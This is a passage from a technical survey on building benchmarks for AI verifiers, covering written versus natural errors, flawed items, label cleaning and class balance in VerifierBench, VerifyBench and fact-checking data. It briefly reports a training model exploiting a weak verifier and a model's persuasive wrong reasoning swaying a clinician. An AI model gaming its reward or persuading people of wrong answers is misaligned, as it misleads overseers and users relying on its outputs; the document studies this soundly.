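A builder who needs incorrect programs could use failed entries from programming contests, which are plentiful and were written by people trying to get the right answer. Ma and colleagues compared such human bugs with those in model-written programs using principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few so that similar items appear close together on a plot. The model bugs clustered tightly, while the human bugs spread widely.

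Test suites built mainly from model-written material missed bugs made by humans much more often than bugs made by models. The random-input suites caught most of the incorrect AtCoder submissions, but they caught every known incorrect submission for only 21.89% of problems.

A benchmark built from contest entries would therefore tend to underestimate how well model-written tests catch bugs in model-written programs, though it would be a better guide to how well they catch bugs in human-written ones. Some of the difference in variety may come from the number of authors, since many contestants are likely to make more varied mistakes than a few models.

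The contest entries contain people's accidental mistakes, so the comparison doesn't directly test bugs planted on purpose. But it does suggest a risk that people planting bugs will draw on mistakes they have seen in other people's code, including ones that models seldom make.

### Matching errors without matching results

Written errors can match natural ones very closely and still be easier to recognize. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to train small models to correct their own mistakes, and checked in detail how well the written errors matched the models' own. They were training generators, and did not measure whether written errors give verifiers accurate scores.

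The models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and learned four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. In a fifth of the training solutions, a program inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues based the wrong steps on errors they had seen trained models make, such as missed carries and wrong digits.

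One test of whether written errors match natural ones used 100 multiplication solutions with natural errors from each of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, in versions trained only on correct solutions. Starting just before the first error in each solution, the program wrote 10,000 wrong versions of the next step. These included an exact copy of the natural error for 95.3% of Qwen's errors, 96.0% of Llama's and 99.0% of Gemma's.

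The training nevertheless carried over poorly to natural errors. In Sudoku, Qwen recognized 94% of the inserted errors but only 8% of the natural ones. In multiplication, Gemma recognized 83% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. Qwen recognized more of the natural multiplication errors (78%, against 100% of the inserted ones), but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the inserted ones.

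Making many attempts makes high coverage easier to achieve. If the program writes a particular error only once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include it. But the number of attempts can't fully explain the high coverage, because in 70% of Qwen's solutions, the program gave the exact natural error a probability above 15%.

A model may also find a wrong step harder to recognize when it made the step itself. If a program inserts 56 where the model would have calculated 54, the model has a good chance of noticing, but if the model calculated 56 itself, it may get 56 again when it checks. Qwen showed some of this behavior in multiplication, repeating the original error in 25% of the cases where it failed to correct one. Verifiers judging output from their own model family may have the same difficulty, but an independent verifier might find the written and natural copies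 of an error equally hard to detect.

Wu and colleagues also tried prompting language models to insert errors. The outputs often contained either an announcement of the mistake, as in some of the PRMBench edits, or a mistake that looked unnatural.

### Training a classifier to separate the two sets

A builder can compare written errors with a smaller sample of natural ones, ideally from the same problems. For PRMBench, the natural errors could come from PRM800K, which supplied PRMBench's correct solutions. Some PRM800K solutions end at the first wrong step, so the builder would need to cut off PRMBench's edited solutions at that point too.

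One check is to train a classifier to tell written errors from natural ones, using equal numbers of each, then test it on problems it hasn't seen. Every solution should be incorrect, so that finding a mistake doesn't reveal which set the solution came from. If the sets are indistinguishable, the classifier will be right about half the time. With 200 test solutions, a score between about 43% and 57% is consistent with guessing.

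A high classifier score shows that the sets differ, but the difference may be unrelated to the errors. One set might have longer steps or a different layout. Reformatting both sets in the same way removes some of these clues, and reading the solutions the classifier was most confident about can reveal others.

A score near 50% is reassuring only if the classifier is strong. OpenAI's small classifiers could barely detect the tampering, while its larger ones did better.

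### Comparing the shares of each type of error

Another check is to sort the natural and written errors by type and compare the proportions. This hypothetical example also gives a verifier's detection rate for each type.

| Type of error | Natural errors (%) | Written errors (%) | Difference (points) | Detection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation | 20 | 50 | 30 | 90 |
| Invalid deduction | 50 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
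| Missing condition | 30 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

distance = (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.3

It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for sets with no types in common. Here, 30% of the written errors would have to change type for the shares to match. A classifier given only each error's type could separate the sets with (1 + 0.3)/2 = 65% accuracy.

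The verifier would detect 72% of the written errors but only 57% of the natural ones. If it detects each type of error at the same rate in both sets, the gap can't exceed the distance multiplied by the difference between its highest and lowest detection rates, which is 0.3 × 60 = 18 points. The same distance would matter much less for a verifier that detected all three types about equally well.

Small samples make the distance look larger than it is. Two samples of 100 errors from the same source, with shares like those of the written set, would typically be about 0.07 apart.

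Giving every error type an equal share of a benchmark doesn't make the mix resemble natural errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of programs that check answers, doesn't estimate how the faults it finds would change a model's benchmark score, because real outputs don't produce the audit's variants at equal rates.

Written and natural errors can match in the share of each type and still differ within a type. In Goyal and Durrett's data, nearly all the rule-written errors that garbled events in the article came from swapped pronouns. One natural error of this type placed two boys in the U.S. Virgin Islands, when they were in the hospital after a trip there. A verifier that catches every swapped pronoun could still miss an error like this.

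### Measuring how likely the generator is to make the error

If the generator's token probabilities are available, a builder can calculate how likely the generator is to write each wrong step, given the problem and the earlier steps. Written errors that are much less probable than the natural ones are mistakes the generator would rarely make. Wu and colleagues instead measured how likely their program was to write the generator's errors. The two measurements can give different results, because a program might occasionally produce every natural error but mostly produce errors that no model makes.

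It is better to look separately at the probabilities of the tokens where the mistake occurs, because an average over the whole step can hide the error. Longer steps have lower probabilities, and taking the geometric mean over the tokens adjusts for length, but it also dilutes the effect of a single unlikely token. Suppose a step has 100 tokens, of which 99 have a probability of 0.9 and one is a wrong digit. Lowering the wrong digit's probability from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10,000 only reduces the average from 0.89 to 0.82.

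A step may also have a low probability because of its wording, especially if a different model wrote it. To test for this, the builder can have the same writer rephrase some correct steps. If the rephrased steps are just as improbable, the wording is probably responsible.

The check can't measure how hard an error is to notice. A low probability also isn't always a fault, since one reason to write errors on purpose is to get rare ones.

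### Comparing how verifiers rank

The most direct check is to run several verifiers on both sets and see whether they rank in the same order on each. This tests whether the written errors can help users choose a verifier, which is what many of them want from a benchmark.

Suppose three verifiers detect 90%, 80% and 70% of the written errors, but 60%, 50% and 40% of the natural ones. The verifiers rank in the same order on both sets, so the written errors can be used to pick the best one. But detection rates on the written errors are all 30 percentage points too high, which would be a serious problem for anyone deciding whether the best verifier is good enough to use.

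Verifier rankings on written and natural errors agree easily when the verifiers range from very weak to very strong, so a builder should include some of similar strength, which are the hardest to choose between. The builder should also leave out, or report separately, any verifiers that helped write the errors or were trained on errors written in the same way.

The natural sample also has to be large enough to rank verifiers reliably. Suppose two verifiers truly detect 70% and 60% of natural errors, and their mistakes are unrelated. With 50 natural errors, the weaker verifier has roughly a 15% chance of scoring higher, which could make a correct ranking from the written set look wrong. With 200, the chance falls to about 2%.

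## Keeping, relabelling or removing flawed items

A flawed item has a defect in its problem, reference answer, output or label, so it has no clear verdict, unlike a wrong solution to a sound problem. Deleting flawed items makes a benchmark's scores easier to interpret, but similar cases will still occur when the verifier is used.

### Four kinds of flaw

An unsound problem is ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, so it has no single right answer. Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *MathClean*, describe a problem about a quadrilateral ABCD in which AB = 8, BC = 4, CD = DA = 10 and the angle at D is 60°. The problem adds that angle BAC is either 30° or 45°. Two sides of 10 with 60° between them make triangle CDA equilateral, so the diagonal AC is also 10. Triangle ABC then has sides of 8, 4 and 10, and the law of cosines gives:

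cos BAC = (8² + 10² − 4²) / (2 × 8 × 10) = 0.925

The angle is about 22°, not 30°, so no such quadrilateral exists. OpenAI's o1 worked out that AC = 10 but still judged the problem sound. Suppose a benchmark includes a solution that uses the 30° angle to calculate an area. Marking it correct would approve an answer to an impossible question, but marking it incorrect would penalize the generator for the question's flaw.

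When a sound problem has a wrong reference answer, each solution is still either correct or incorrect, but its stored label may be wrong. If it is, a verifier that solves the problem itself is penalised for a correct verdict. By contrast, if an answer matcher is meant to compare an answer with the reference it receives, it is correct to report a mismatch between them.

A broken output stops early, repeats itself or refuses to answer. Whether it can be clearly labelled correct or incorrect depends on what the benchmark tests. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model is asked to calculate how fast a falling droplet of molten lead loses heat, and its response stops mid-word. An answer matcher has no final answer to compare, so Liu and colleagues label the item "Invalid". But the response had already left out the 4/3 in the formula for the volume of a sphere and treated 1/16 of an inch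 as 1/16 of a foot, so a benchmark of process errors could label it incorrect.

The label is disputed when qualified people check an item and still disagree. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from fact checking, where the verifier decides whether a document supports a statement. A model judged one statement supported because it took "Red Devils" and "United" to be the same football club, Manchester United. A reader who didn't know the nickname might reach the opposite verdict. Neither would be wrong, because the instructions don't specify how much outside knowledge a reader may use.

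All four kinds of flaw will occur when a verifier is in use. People write ambiguous questions, collections of training problems contain wrong answers, and generators reach their length limit before finishing a solution. Experts, if asked, would also disagree about some of the solutions a verifier checks.

### Four policies

A builder can remove a flawed item, repair it, keep it under a third label, or keep it with a mark that lets users decide.

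Removal is the simplest option, and several of the benchmarks described earlier use it. ProcessBench dropped the roughly 30% of solutions that failed its annotation, Hard2Verify dropped degenerate outputs, and Ficek and colleagues dropped programs that failed completely for trivial reasons. Removal lets the builder defend every remaining label. But experts disagree more about hard problems, and long solutions are more likely to hit a length limit, so removal can leave a benchmark that is easier and tidier than the target distribution. Users also don't learn how the verifier handles an incomplete solution.

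Repairing an item works best when the fault is in the reference answer or a label. The builder corrects the reference and then rechecks every solution to that problem. Repairing the problem itself is riskier because the generator answered the old version. If a builder deleted the condition about angle BAC from the quadrilateral problem, a solution that used the condition would become incorrect, even though the generator followed the problem as it was given, so the builder would need to sample new solutions. Finishing a cut-off output has a similar drawback because the generator never wrote the resulting solution.

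A third label requires the verifier to detect the flaw. This works for unsound problems and broken outputs, which a careful verifier can recognize from the item. It works badly for disputed labels, because a verifier that gave a firm verdict with good reasons would be marked wrong over an expert disagreement it had no way of knowing about. The label also excludes verifiers that can return only two verdicts, unless the builder decides how to translate those verdicts.

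Marking an item takes little effort and is easy to reverse. A user who wants clean labels can filter out the marked items, and a user who wants difficult items can study the marked ones. But two users may then report different scores on what looks like the same benchmark. The builder can limit the confusion by naming one version as the default and asking everyone to report their score on it.

### VerifierBench and its "Invalid" class

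The fullest trial of a third label is the VerifierBench that Liu and colleagues built for answer matching. They collected 1,325,293 responses from 53 models on 16 existing benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning puzzles. They reduced this collection in several steps:

- Three sizes of Qwen2.5 judged each response without writing out any reasoning. For some of the mathematics, Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, joined them. If the verdicts agreed, Liu and colleagues removed the response as too easy.
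- DeepSeek-V3 judged the rest with several prompts that did ask for reasoning. Responses on which its verdicts agreed became training data.
- A script removed duplicate responses, most of which were invalid. DeepSeek-V3 also looked for proofs, open-ended questions and incomplete reference answers, which Liu and colleagues considered unsuitable for the test.
- People labelled the remaining 5,000 or so. Most turned out to be incorrect, so Liu and colleagues removed some of the incorrect responses that resembled one another.

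The final test has 2,817 items, of which 1,092 are correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid. The selection steps changed the invalid share, so its final value of 7.1% does not estimate how often flaws occur. The first step removed any flawed response on which the small models agreed, and the script removed mainly invalid responses. Removing some of the incorrect responses then brought the invalid share back up.

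Even with the third label, Liu and colleagues still excluded proofs, open-ended questions, and numerical answers for which it was unclear how much rounding to allow.

Their guidelines list seven patterns that make an item invalid. Three concern the problem or its reference answer, such as missing text or a reference that answers only some of the parts. The other four concern the output, which may be cut off, garbled, endlessly repetitive, or a request for more information or internet access. None of the seven covers a reference answer that is complete but wrong, although the paper names incorrect reference answers as one source of flawed samples.

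### How verifiers do on invalid items

Liu and colleagues gave verifiers a two-label and a three-label score. The two-label score counts invalid items as incorrect, so a verifier gets credit for either verdict. The three-label score gives credit only for the right one. The table shows average accuracy over the four subject areas and macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the three classes and so gives the 199 invalid items as much weight as the 1,526 incorrect ones. The last column is calculated from the accuracies and the number of items in each area, assuming that both scores come from the same verdicts.

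| Verifier | Two-label accuracy (%) | Three-label accuracy (%) | Three-label macro-F1 (%) | Items confused between incorrect and invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 67.7 | 60.0 | about 244 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1 | 74.4 | 67.8 | about 184 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1 | 74.4 | 60.9 | about 135 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8 | 89.4 | 88.3 | about 48 |

General models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did much worse on the invalid class than on the other two. Liu and colleagues looked through the results and concluded that these models often overlook repetition and cut-off text. That doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's errors, because it mixed up the incorrect and invalid classes on about 244 items, and only 199 items are invalid. It must also have labelled at least 45 incorrect answers as invalid.

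CompassVerifier, a family of three answer matchers, did far better. Liu and colleagues made it by training Qwen2.5 models on 96,832 examples, 54,420 of them from the same pipeline as the test. Another 24,294 were written to cover the kinds of mistake that human reviewers had found in verifiers, and 18,118 trained it to recognize different forms of the same formula. The general models had only a short prompt explaining the three labels. Some of CompassVerifier's lead therefore comes from learning how Liu and colleagues distinguish incorrect from invalid, which is useful mainly to people who make the distinction the same way.

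Liu and colleagues argue that invalid responses need their own class because a model in training could exploit a verifier that handles them badly. Their training experiment doesn't test this, because the reward was 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong answer. A small Qwen3 model trained with CompassVerifier-32B reached 21.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 8.9% when Math-Verify supplied the reward. The gain is evidence that CompassVerifier matches answers better than Math-Verify, but a verifier with two labels might have done just as well.

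### One label or two

Spotting unsound problems and spotting broken outputs take different skills. A reader can often recognise a cut-off response from its last line without knowing any mathematics, but finding the contradiction in the quadrilateral problem takes a calculation.

A single "invalid" label for broken outputs and for items with a faulty problem or reference hides how well a verifier detects each kind. The published counts for VerifierBench don't show how many of the 199 invalid items are of each kind, but suppose that 150 are broken outputs and 49 have a faulty problem or reference. A verifier that detects 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second would find about 140 of the 199, or 70%. A user might reasonably conclude that the verifier is fairly good at noticing bad problems, when it misses 90% of them.

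VerifierBench's instructions to verifiers make the problem worse. The standard prompt tells the verifier that the question is valid and the reference answer is always correct, and never to question either. It allows the "Invalid" verdict only for faults in the response. If the question is missing half its text and the response is complete, a verifier that follows the prompt can't return "Invalid", the label the annotators chose. Two of the longer prompts divide "Invalid" into incomplete, repetitive and refusal, with no option for a flawed question.

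Unsound problems also change what counts as a good response. When a problem lacks a necessary condition, the best response points this out. Under Liu and colleagues' guidelines, a response that reasons at length and concludes that the question is unanswerable is incorrect, and one that asks for more information is invalid. Both rules make sense for sound problems, but a verifier should be able to accept such responses when the problem is unsound, which requires a separate label for the problem.

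The two flaws also have different remedies. A user who gets a broken output can sample another one or raise the length limit. More samples won't help with an unsound problem, so somebody has to correct or discard it. It is therefore better to use two fields, one for whether the problem is sound and one for whether the output is complete. An item can then be marked with both flaws, and a user who needs a single "Invalid" class can combine the fields.

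In some datasets, such as MathClean and ValiMath, the whole task is to detect unsound mathematics questions. MathClean has 2,000 sound questions and 2,000 faulty ones, with the faulty ones divided equally among unclear wording, missing conditions, contradictions and unrealistic situations. Liang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write questions with particular faults, based on problems from GSM8K and MATH, and graduate students checked the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best accuracy on questions based on GSM8K, at 76.3%, and o1-mini had the best on those based on MATH, at 77.0%. Guessing would score 50%. These models date from 2024, so current ones may do considerably better.

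A builder shouldn't treat every fault in MathClean as a reason to withhold a verdict. In one of its unrealistic questions, about a skipping competition, Sam completes 1.5 more skips than Jeff in the first round. Nobody can do half a skip, but the question still has a definite answer, an average of 14.875 skips per round for Jeff, so a solution that gets 20 is wrong. MathClean's faults may also differ from those in real benchmarks because a model wrote them on purpose, just as written errors in solutions can differ from natural ones.

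### Marking items and leaving the choice to users

Recchia and colleagues marked doubtful items throughout *FindTheFlaws*. They labelled 97 of the 319 medical questions "unreliable" because neither of the two clinicians who answered each one chose the answer in the key. The key may be wrong, or the question may be hard. Other cases could arise because the clinicians had mostly trained in Britain, while the questions assume American practice. All 97 stay in the dataset, but the published scores cover only the other 222.

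The share is high partly because Recchia and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4 got wrong according to the answer key, and a capable model might appear to fail because the key is wrong.

The mark also depended on what the clinicians knew. They saw the model's answer and reasoning, but for the first 149 questions they weren't told that the questions were difficult for the model. For the last 170, they knew that the model was right only 20% of the time. The share of questions marked reliable rose from 63.1% to 75.3%. One clinician, who answered every question, agreed with the model less often after the warning (57.6%, down from 69.1%) and with the answer key more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The later questions may have been easier, but the model's arguments seem to have persuaded this clinician of some wrong answers. If so, some of the 97 questions marked unreliable got that mark because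 the model was persuasive, not because the question was flawed.

A different mark, "inferior question", applies to 20 items in the CELS dataset. For two questions about surgery, a reviewer thought an unlisted option would have been better than either of those offered. The other 18 are among the 48 questions about Lojban grammar. One expert argued that neither sentence offered was grammatical, while the other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about the rule and that the official answer was clearly the better of the two. Recchia and colleagues let researchers decide whether to include these questions.

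CELS labels a sentence "ambiguous" if only one reviewer found a problem with it. Such sentences stay in the data but are left out of the scores. They make up 890 of the 4,843 sentences (18%), and 32% of the sentences that at least one reviewer criticized. The scores therefore cover only the errors that at least two experts noticed independently, which are probably easier to detect than the rest.

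Marking an item "unreliable" is more useful if the mark comes with a reason. The item could have a wrong answer key, be a hard question or reflect a difference between countries, and a user may want to treat these cases differently. Storing what each clinician answered, and why, lets the user decide how to treat each item.

### Cleaning labels can change the ranking

Seo and colleagues used 14 fact-checking datasets to measure how verifiers' scores change when a builder corrects wrong labels and sets ambiguous items aside. Before looking at any labels, they had a language model filter out unverifiable statements, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to. The filter removed about 42% of the statements. Another filter removed statements copied almost word for word from the document, and 1,749 items remained after balancing.

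Reading every item would have taken too long, so Seo and colleagues used models to find the suspicious ones. Four large models judged each statement and gave their reasons. If any model contradicted the dataset's label, the researchers used three further prompts to have GPT-4o-mini check whether that model's reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. The 344 items with a contradiction that passed all three checks, about a fifth of the total, went to human reviewers. Five of the researchers shared the reviewing, with two reading each item and the accompanying reasoning for about four minutes.

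Of the 344 items the models had singled out, 159 were ambiguous and 117 had the wrong label. In the other 68, the model was wrong. The 276 flawed items made up about 16% of the full 1,749 and 80% of those singled out. Ambiguity came most often from incomplete or indirect information in the document (38%), followed by vague wording (30%) and reliance on outside knowledge (20%).

Seo and colleagues then corrected the 117 labels and moved the ambiguous items to a separate set called GrayFacts. The table shows the scores of five of the nine verifiers they ranked, before and after the cleaning. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements.

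| Verifier | Before cleaning (%) | Rank | After cleaning (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-distilled Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

After the cleaning, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact checking, fell from second place to fifth and trailed o1 by more than four points. A user looking at the earlier results might have chosen it over o1 for both price and accuracy.

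The way Seo and colleagues searched for flaws may have exaggerated the fall. They could find a wrong label only if at least one of four large general models contradicted it. If all four accepted a wrong label and MiniCheck rejected it, the error stayed in the data and still counts against MiniCheck. They left the four models out of the ranking to avoid bias, but the other general models probably share some of their mistakes. Reviewing a random sample of the other 1,405 items would have shown roughly how many wrong labels the search missed.

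Repairing labels also left the data less balanced. About half the items had been supported and half unsupported, but the cleaned set has 897 supported statements and 693 unsupported ones. One dataset of news summaries went from 47 of each to 62 supported and 21 unsupported.

The 16% applies only to this collection. The filter for unverifiable statements had already removed many flawed items, and was so strict that it probably removed sound ones too. When Seo and colleagues ran it on 100 statements from each dataset, it rejected 6 from one dataset and 85 from another.

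### What removal hides

Suppose a builder drops 30% of items because experts disagreed about them. A verifier gets 80% of the kept items right and would get 55% of the dropped ones right. Its score on all the items would be:

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 55% = 72.5%

The published 80% is then 7.5 points too high for a user who will meet both kinds of item. It can also mislead someone choosing between verifiers. A second verifier that scores 78% on the kept items and 65% on the dropped ones would score 74.1% overall, so it is the better choice despite its lower published score.

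The 55% can rarely be measured, because the builder dropped those items for lack of an agreed label, so there is nothing to compare the verifier's verdicts with. A user who knows nothing about the dropped items can conclude only that the overall score lies between 56%, if the verifier gets them all wrong, and 86%, if it gets them all right.

Using the original labels doesn't solve this. When Seo and colleagues tried it on GrayFacts, o1 had a macro-F1 of only 9.4%, below the 13.5% of the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and random guessing would do far better than either. They suggest that the source datasets followed different conventions for ambiguous cases. The way items were selected probably matters too, since an item could enter GrayFacts only if a large model had contradicted its label. A similar model will tend to contradict the same labels and so score very low.

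Verifiers can be compared with one another without labels. The verdicts of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched on 85.3% of the cleaned items but only 69.2% of GrayFacts. The choice of verifier therefore matters more on ambiguous items, though agreement rates can't show which verifier is right.

A builder can recover part of the missing score by giving experts more time. Some of the dropped items may have no right verdict, while others are merely hard. Suppose experts discuss a random 100 of the dropped items and settle 60, and the verifier is right on 33 of those, or 55%. The 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 67%. If the sample is typical, 18% of the original items were hard but had a verdict, and 12% had none. The verifier's score on every item with a verdict is then:

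(0.7 × 80% + 0.18 × 55%) / 0.88 = 74.9%

The builder can publish this figure next to the 80%, together with the 12%.

### Choosing a policy

The same item can look flawed for several reasons, so it helps to check for them in a fixed order:

1. Check whether the output is complete. If it is cut off, repetitive or a refusal, record that. On a benchmark of process errors, it can still be labelled incorrect if it contains a clear mistake.
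2. Have someone solve the problem without seeing the solution. If they find a contradiction, a missing condition or two defensible answers, mark the problem as unsound.
3. Compare their answer with the reference. If the reference is wrong, correct it and relabel every solution to that problem.
4. Treat the label as disputed only if experts still disagree after these checks. Many disagreements about a solution are really about an ambiguous problem, and the second step will already have found those.

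What to do next depends on what the verifier is for.

| Flaw | Best-of-N | Training | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound problem | Remove | Keep under its own label | Keep under its own label |
| Wrong reference | Repair | Repair, and keep the original as a separate test | Repair |
| Broken output | Keep as incorrect | Keep under its own label | Keep under its own label |
| Disputed label | Mark, and leave out of the main score | Mark, and leave out of the main score | Mark, and store each expert's reasons |

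In best-of-N, the verifier only has to avoid choosing a broken output, so an ordinary rejection is enough. If the problem is contradictory, no answer should be chosen over the others, so the item can't help predict how well the verifier chooses.

Training requires more distinctions between flawed items. A cut-off response should earn no reward, but a developer may want to know that the length limit caused the failure. Developers should remove unsound problems from the training set, because rewarding any particular answer would teach the model to ignore the contradiction in the problem. If the verifier will receive reference answers during training, some of them will be wrong, so a separate test should measure how often it detects wrong references.

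A human reviewer benefits most from an explanation, so for an unsound problem the benchmark should test whether the verifier can identify the missing or contradictory condition. When experts disagree about a solution, their reasons let a user apply a consistent standard. For example, a mathematician who wants every step fully justified can count a disputed gap as an error, while one who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can accept it.

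## Setting the shares of correct, incorrect and difficult solutions

The builder of a benchmark decides how many correct, incorrect and difficult solutions to keep, and changing these proportions can change which verifier scores highest. A benchmark can therefore give a misleading score even if all its solutions are unedited and have sound labels.

### The mix of errors

A verifier's detection rate is an average over types of error, weighted by how common each type is:

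detection rate = sum over types of (share of errors of that type × rate at which the verifier catches it)

Suppose verifier A catches 90% of arithmetic errors but only 30% of missing justifications, while verifier B catches 60% of each. If 80% of a benchmark's errors are arithmetic and the rest are missing justifications, A detects 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of them and B detects 60%. If only 20% are arithmetic, A detects 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%, and B still detects 60%.

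Both results are correct, but each holds only for its own mix. A user who checks calculations should choose A, and one who checks proofs should probably choose B. Publishing the rate for each type lets both users work this out, but publishing a single pooled rate doesn't.

A builder can change the mix of errors without meaning to. Suppose half of a generator's errors are arithmetic and half are missing justifications, so that verifiers A and B both detect 60% of them. The builder then drops every solution on which experts disagree. If experts agree on 95% of the arithmetic errors but only 60% of the missing justifications, 61% of the remaining errors are arithmetic. A now detects 67% of the errors and appears better than B.

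### The share of correct solutions

The share of correct solutions doesn't affect the acceptance or detection rate, as long as the solutions of each kind stay the same. It does affect how far a user can trust a verdict. Lu and colleagues give the formula for accepted solutions. If c is the share of all solutions that are correct:

share of accepted solutions that are correct = c × acceptance rate / (c × acceptance rate + (1 − c) × (1 − detection rate))

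The table applies this to a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and detects 80% of incorrect ones. The last column gives the matching figure for rejections.

| Correct among all solutions (%) | Correct among accepted solutions (%) | Incorrect among rejected solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 99.5 | 14 |
| 90 | 98 | 47 |
| 50 | 82 | 89 |
| 10 | 33 | 99 |

A developer who trains a model on very hard problems might be in the bottom row. Only a tenth of the attempts are correct, so two thirds of the rewarded attempts are wrong. For a reviewer who checks the output of a strong model, as in the top row, six out of seven rejected solutions are correct.

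*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, gives a real example of the reviewer's problem. If 2% of citations are bad, only 4.0% of the citations that GPT-5.1 flags are bad, or about 24 false alarms for each bad citation it catches. These figures imply that GPT-5.1 is about twice as likely to flag a bad citation as a good one. On a set where half the citations were bad, about two thirds of its flags would be right, and it would look far more useful.

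The benchmark's developers point out that the ranking of tools carries over to any share of bad citations, because it rests on detection and false-alarm rates that don't depend on that share. This holds when tools are ranked by how often their flags are right, but a ranking by accuracy can reverse as the share changes. For example, one verifier might accept 98% of correct solutions and detect 50% of incorrect ones, while another accepts 80% and detects 90%. When half the solutions are correct, the first verifier has an accuracy of 74% and the second has 85%. When 90% are correct, the first has 93% and the second has 81%.

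The argument also depends on the two rates staying fixed, and they may change with the generator. A stronger generator produces more correct solutions, and Zhou and colleagues found that its remaining errors are harder to detect. If c rises from 50% to 90% while the detection rate falls from 80% to 50%, 94% of accepted solutions are correct, not the 98% in the table.

It is sensible to measure the two rates on roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, even if the target distribution is very uneven. If 100 of 1,000 solutions are correct, an acceptance rate of 90% on those 100 has a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with under 3 points if 500 are correct. Users can then put their own value of c into the formula.

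### How VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard were balanced

*VerifyBench* from Zhejiang University has two parts that test answer matchers, and its builders chose the solutions for each part very differently. For the standard part, they collected questions from 41 sources and had 22 models answer 8,000 of them, which gave 176,000 solutions. Llama-3.3-70B gave each solution a preliminary verdict. The builders kept two accepted and two rejected solutions per question, and people labelled all four. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The questions are split equally among those with numerical answers, expressions, multiple-choice answers and answers in words.

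For VerifyBench-Hard, the builders used five language models to filter for difficulty, kept only solutions on which the models split three to two, and sampled 2,000 of these across subjects and sources. After people labelled them and the builders removed unsuitable ones, 1,000 were left, of which only 291 are correct. The builders say this imbalance results from "natural sampling" and explain it by larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers. But the share of correct solutions depends on which five models did the filtering, so it doesn't measure how often any generator is right.

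(Ant Group's *VerifyBench* is a separate benchmark. It has 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with one response from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Of these responses, 45% are correct, so the balance there comes from one generator's success on one set of questions.)

The table gives plain accuracy on both parts of the Zhejiang benchmark for ten of the verifiers tested.

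| Verifier | Helped choose the Hard items | VerifyBench (%) | VerifyBench-Hard (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything (calculated) | no | 50.00 | 70.90 | +20.90 |
| Math-Verify | no | 66.95 | 76.00 | +9.05 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | no | 92.55 | 87.90 | −4.65 |
| gpt-oss-120B | no | 95.85 | 87.90 | −7.95 |
| GPT-4o | no | 93.15 | 72.60 | −20.55 |
| phi-4 | no | 89.35 | 56.60 | −32.75 |
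| Qwen3-32B | yes | 95.80 | 71.80 | −24.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | 83.25 | 54.70 | −28.55 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | yes | 94.00 | 65.40 | −28.60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | yes | 92.35 | 62.40 | −29.95 |
| Llama-4-Scout | yes | 90.01 | 48.50 | −41.51 |

Math-Verify, the rule-based checker, overtakes GPT-4o on VerifyBench-Hard, but it need not be any better at judging difficult solutions. It would get both of its scores by accepting 45.3% of correct solutions and rejecting 88.6% of incorrect ones on each set, since a verifier that tends to reject gains when 71% of the solutions are incorrect. The larger share of incorrect solutions doesn't explain GPT-4o's fall. If its two rates had stayed the same, it would have scored at least 90% on the harder set, so the items must be harder for it.

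The standard set's equal quarters also affect which verifier ranks higher. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, scores 73.05% on that set, and Math-Verify scores 66.95%. But Math-Verify is right on 85.6% of the numerical answers and 75.6% of the expressions, compared with 72.2% and 70.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. For a user whose answers are 90% numbers and 10% expressions, Math-Verify would score 84.6% and Llama-3.1-8B 72.0%. This is the same kind of reversal as between verifiers A and B, but it comes from real data and depends on the types of answer instead of the types of error.

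### Selecting items that particular models get wrong

Choosing difficult solutions by running models on them counts against those models. When five verifiers split three to two on a solution, either two or three of them must be right. The average accuracy of the five on VerifyBench-Hard therefore had to be between 40% and 60%, however good they were. Their published scores average 60.6%, compared with 91.1% on the standard set. (The average can slightly exceed 60% if the models gave some different verdicts when tested again.)

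An outside verifier has no such limit. If it is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the five, it will still be right on about 90% of the selected solutions. A verifier related to the five probably shares some of their mistakes, and so loses some of this advantage.

The scores fit this explanation but don't prove it. The five models that chose the items lost between 24 and 42 points, while the other general language models lost between 8 and 33. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-235B, which belong to the same family as two of the five, each lost about 23. But phi-4, from Microsoft, lost more points than four of the five did, and CompassVerifier-32B lost under 5 even though Liu and colleagues built it from a Qwen2.5 model. Some of the models that lost the most points may simply be weaker on hard cases.

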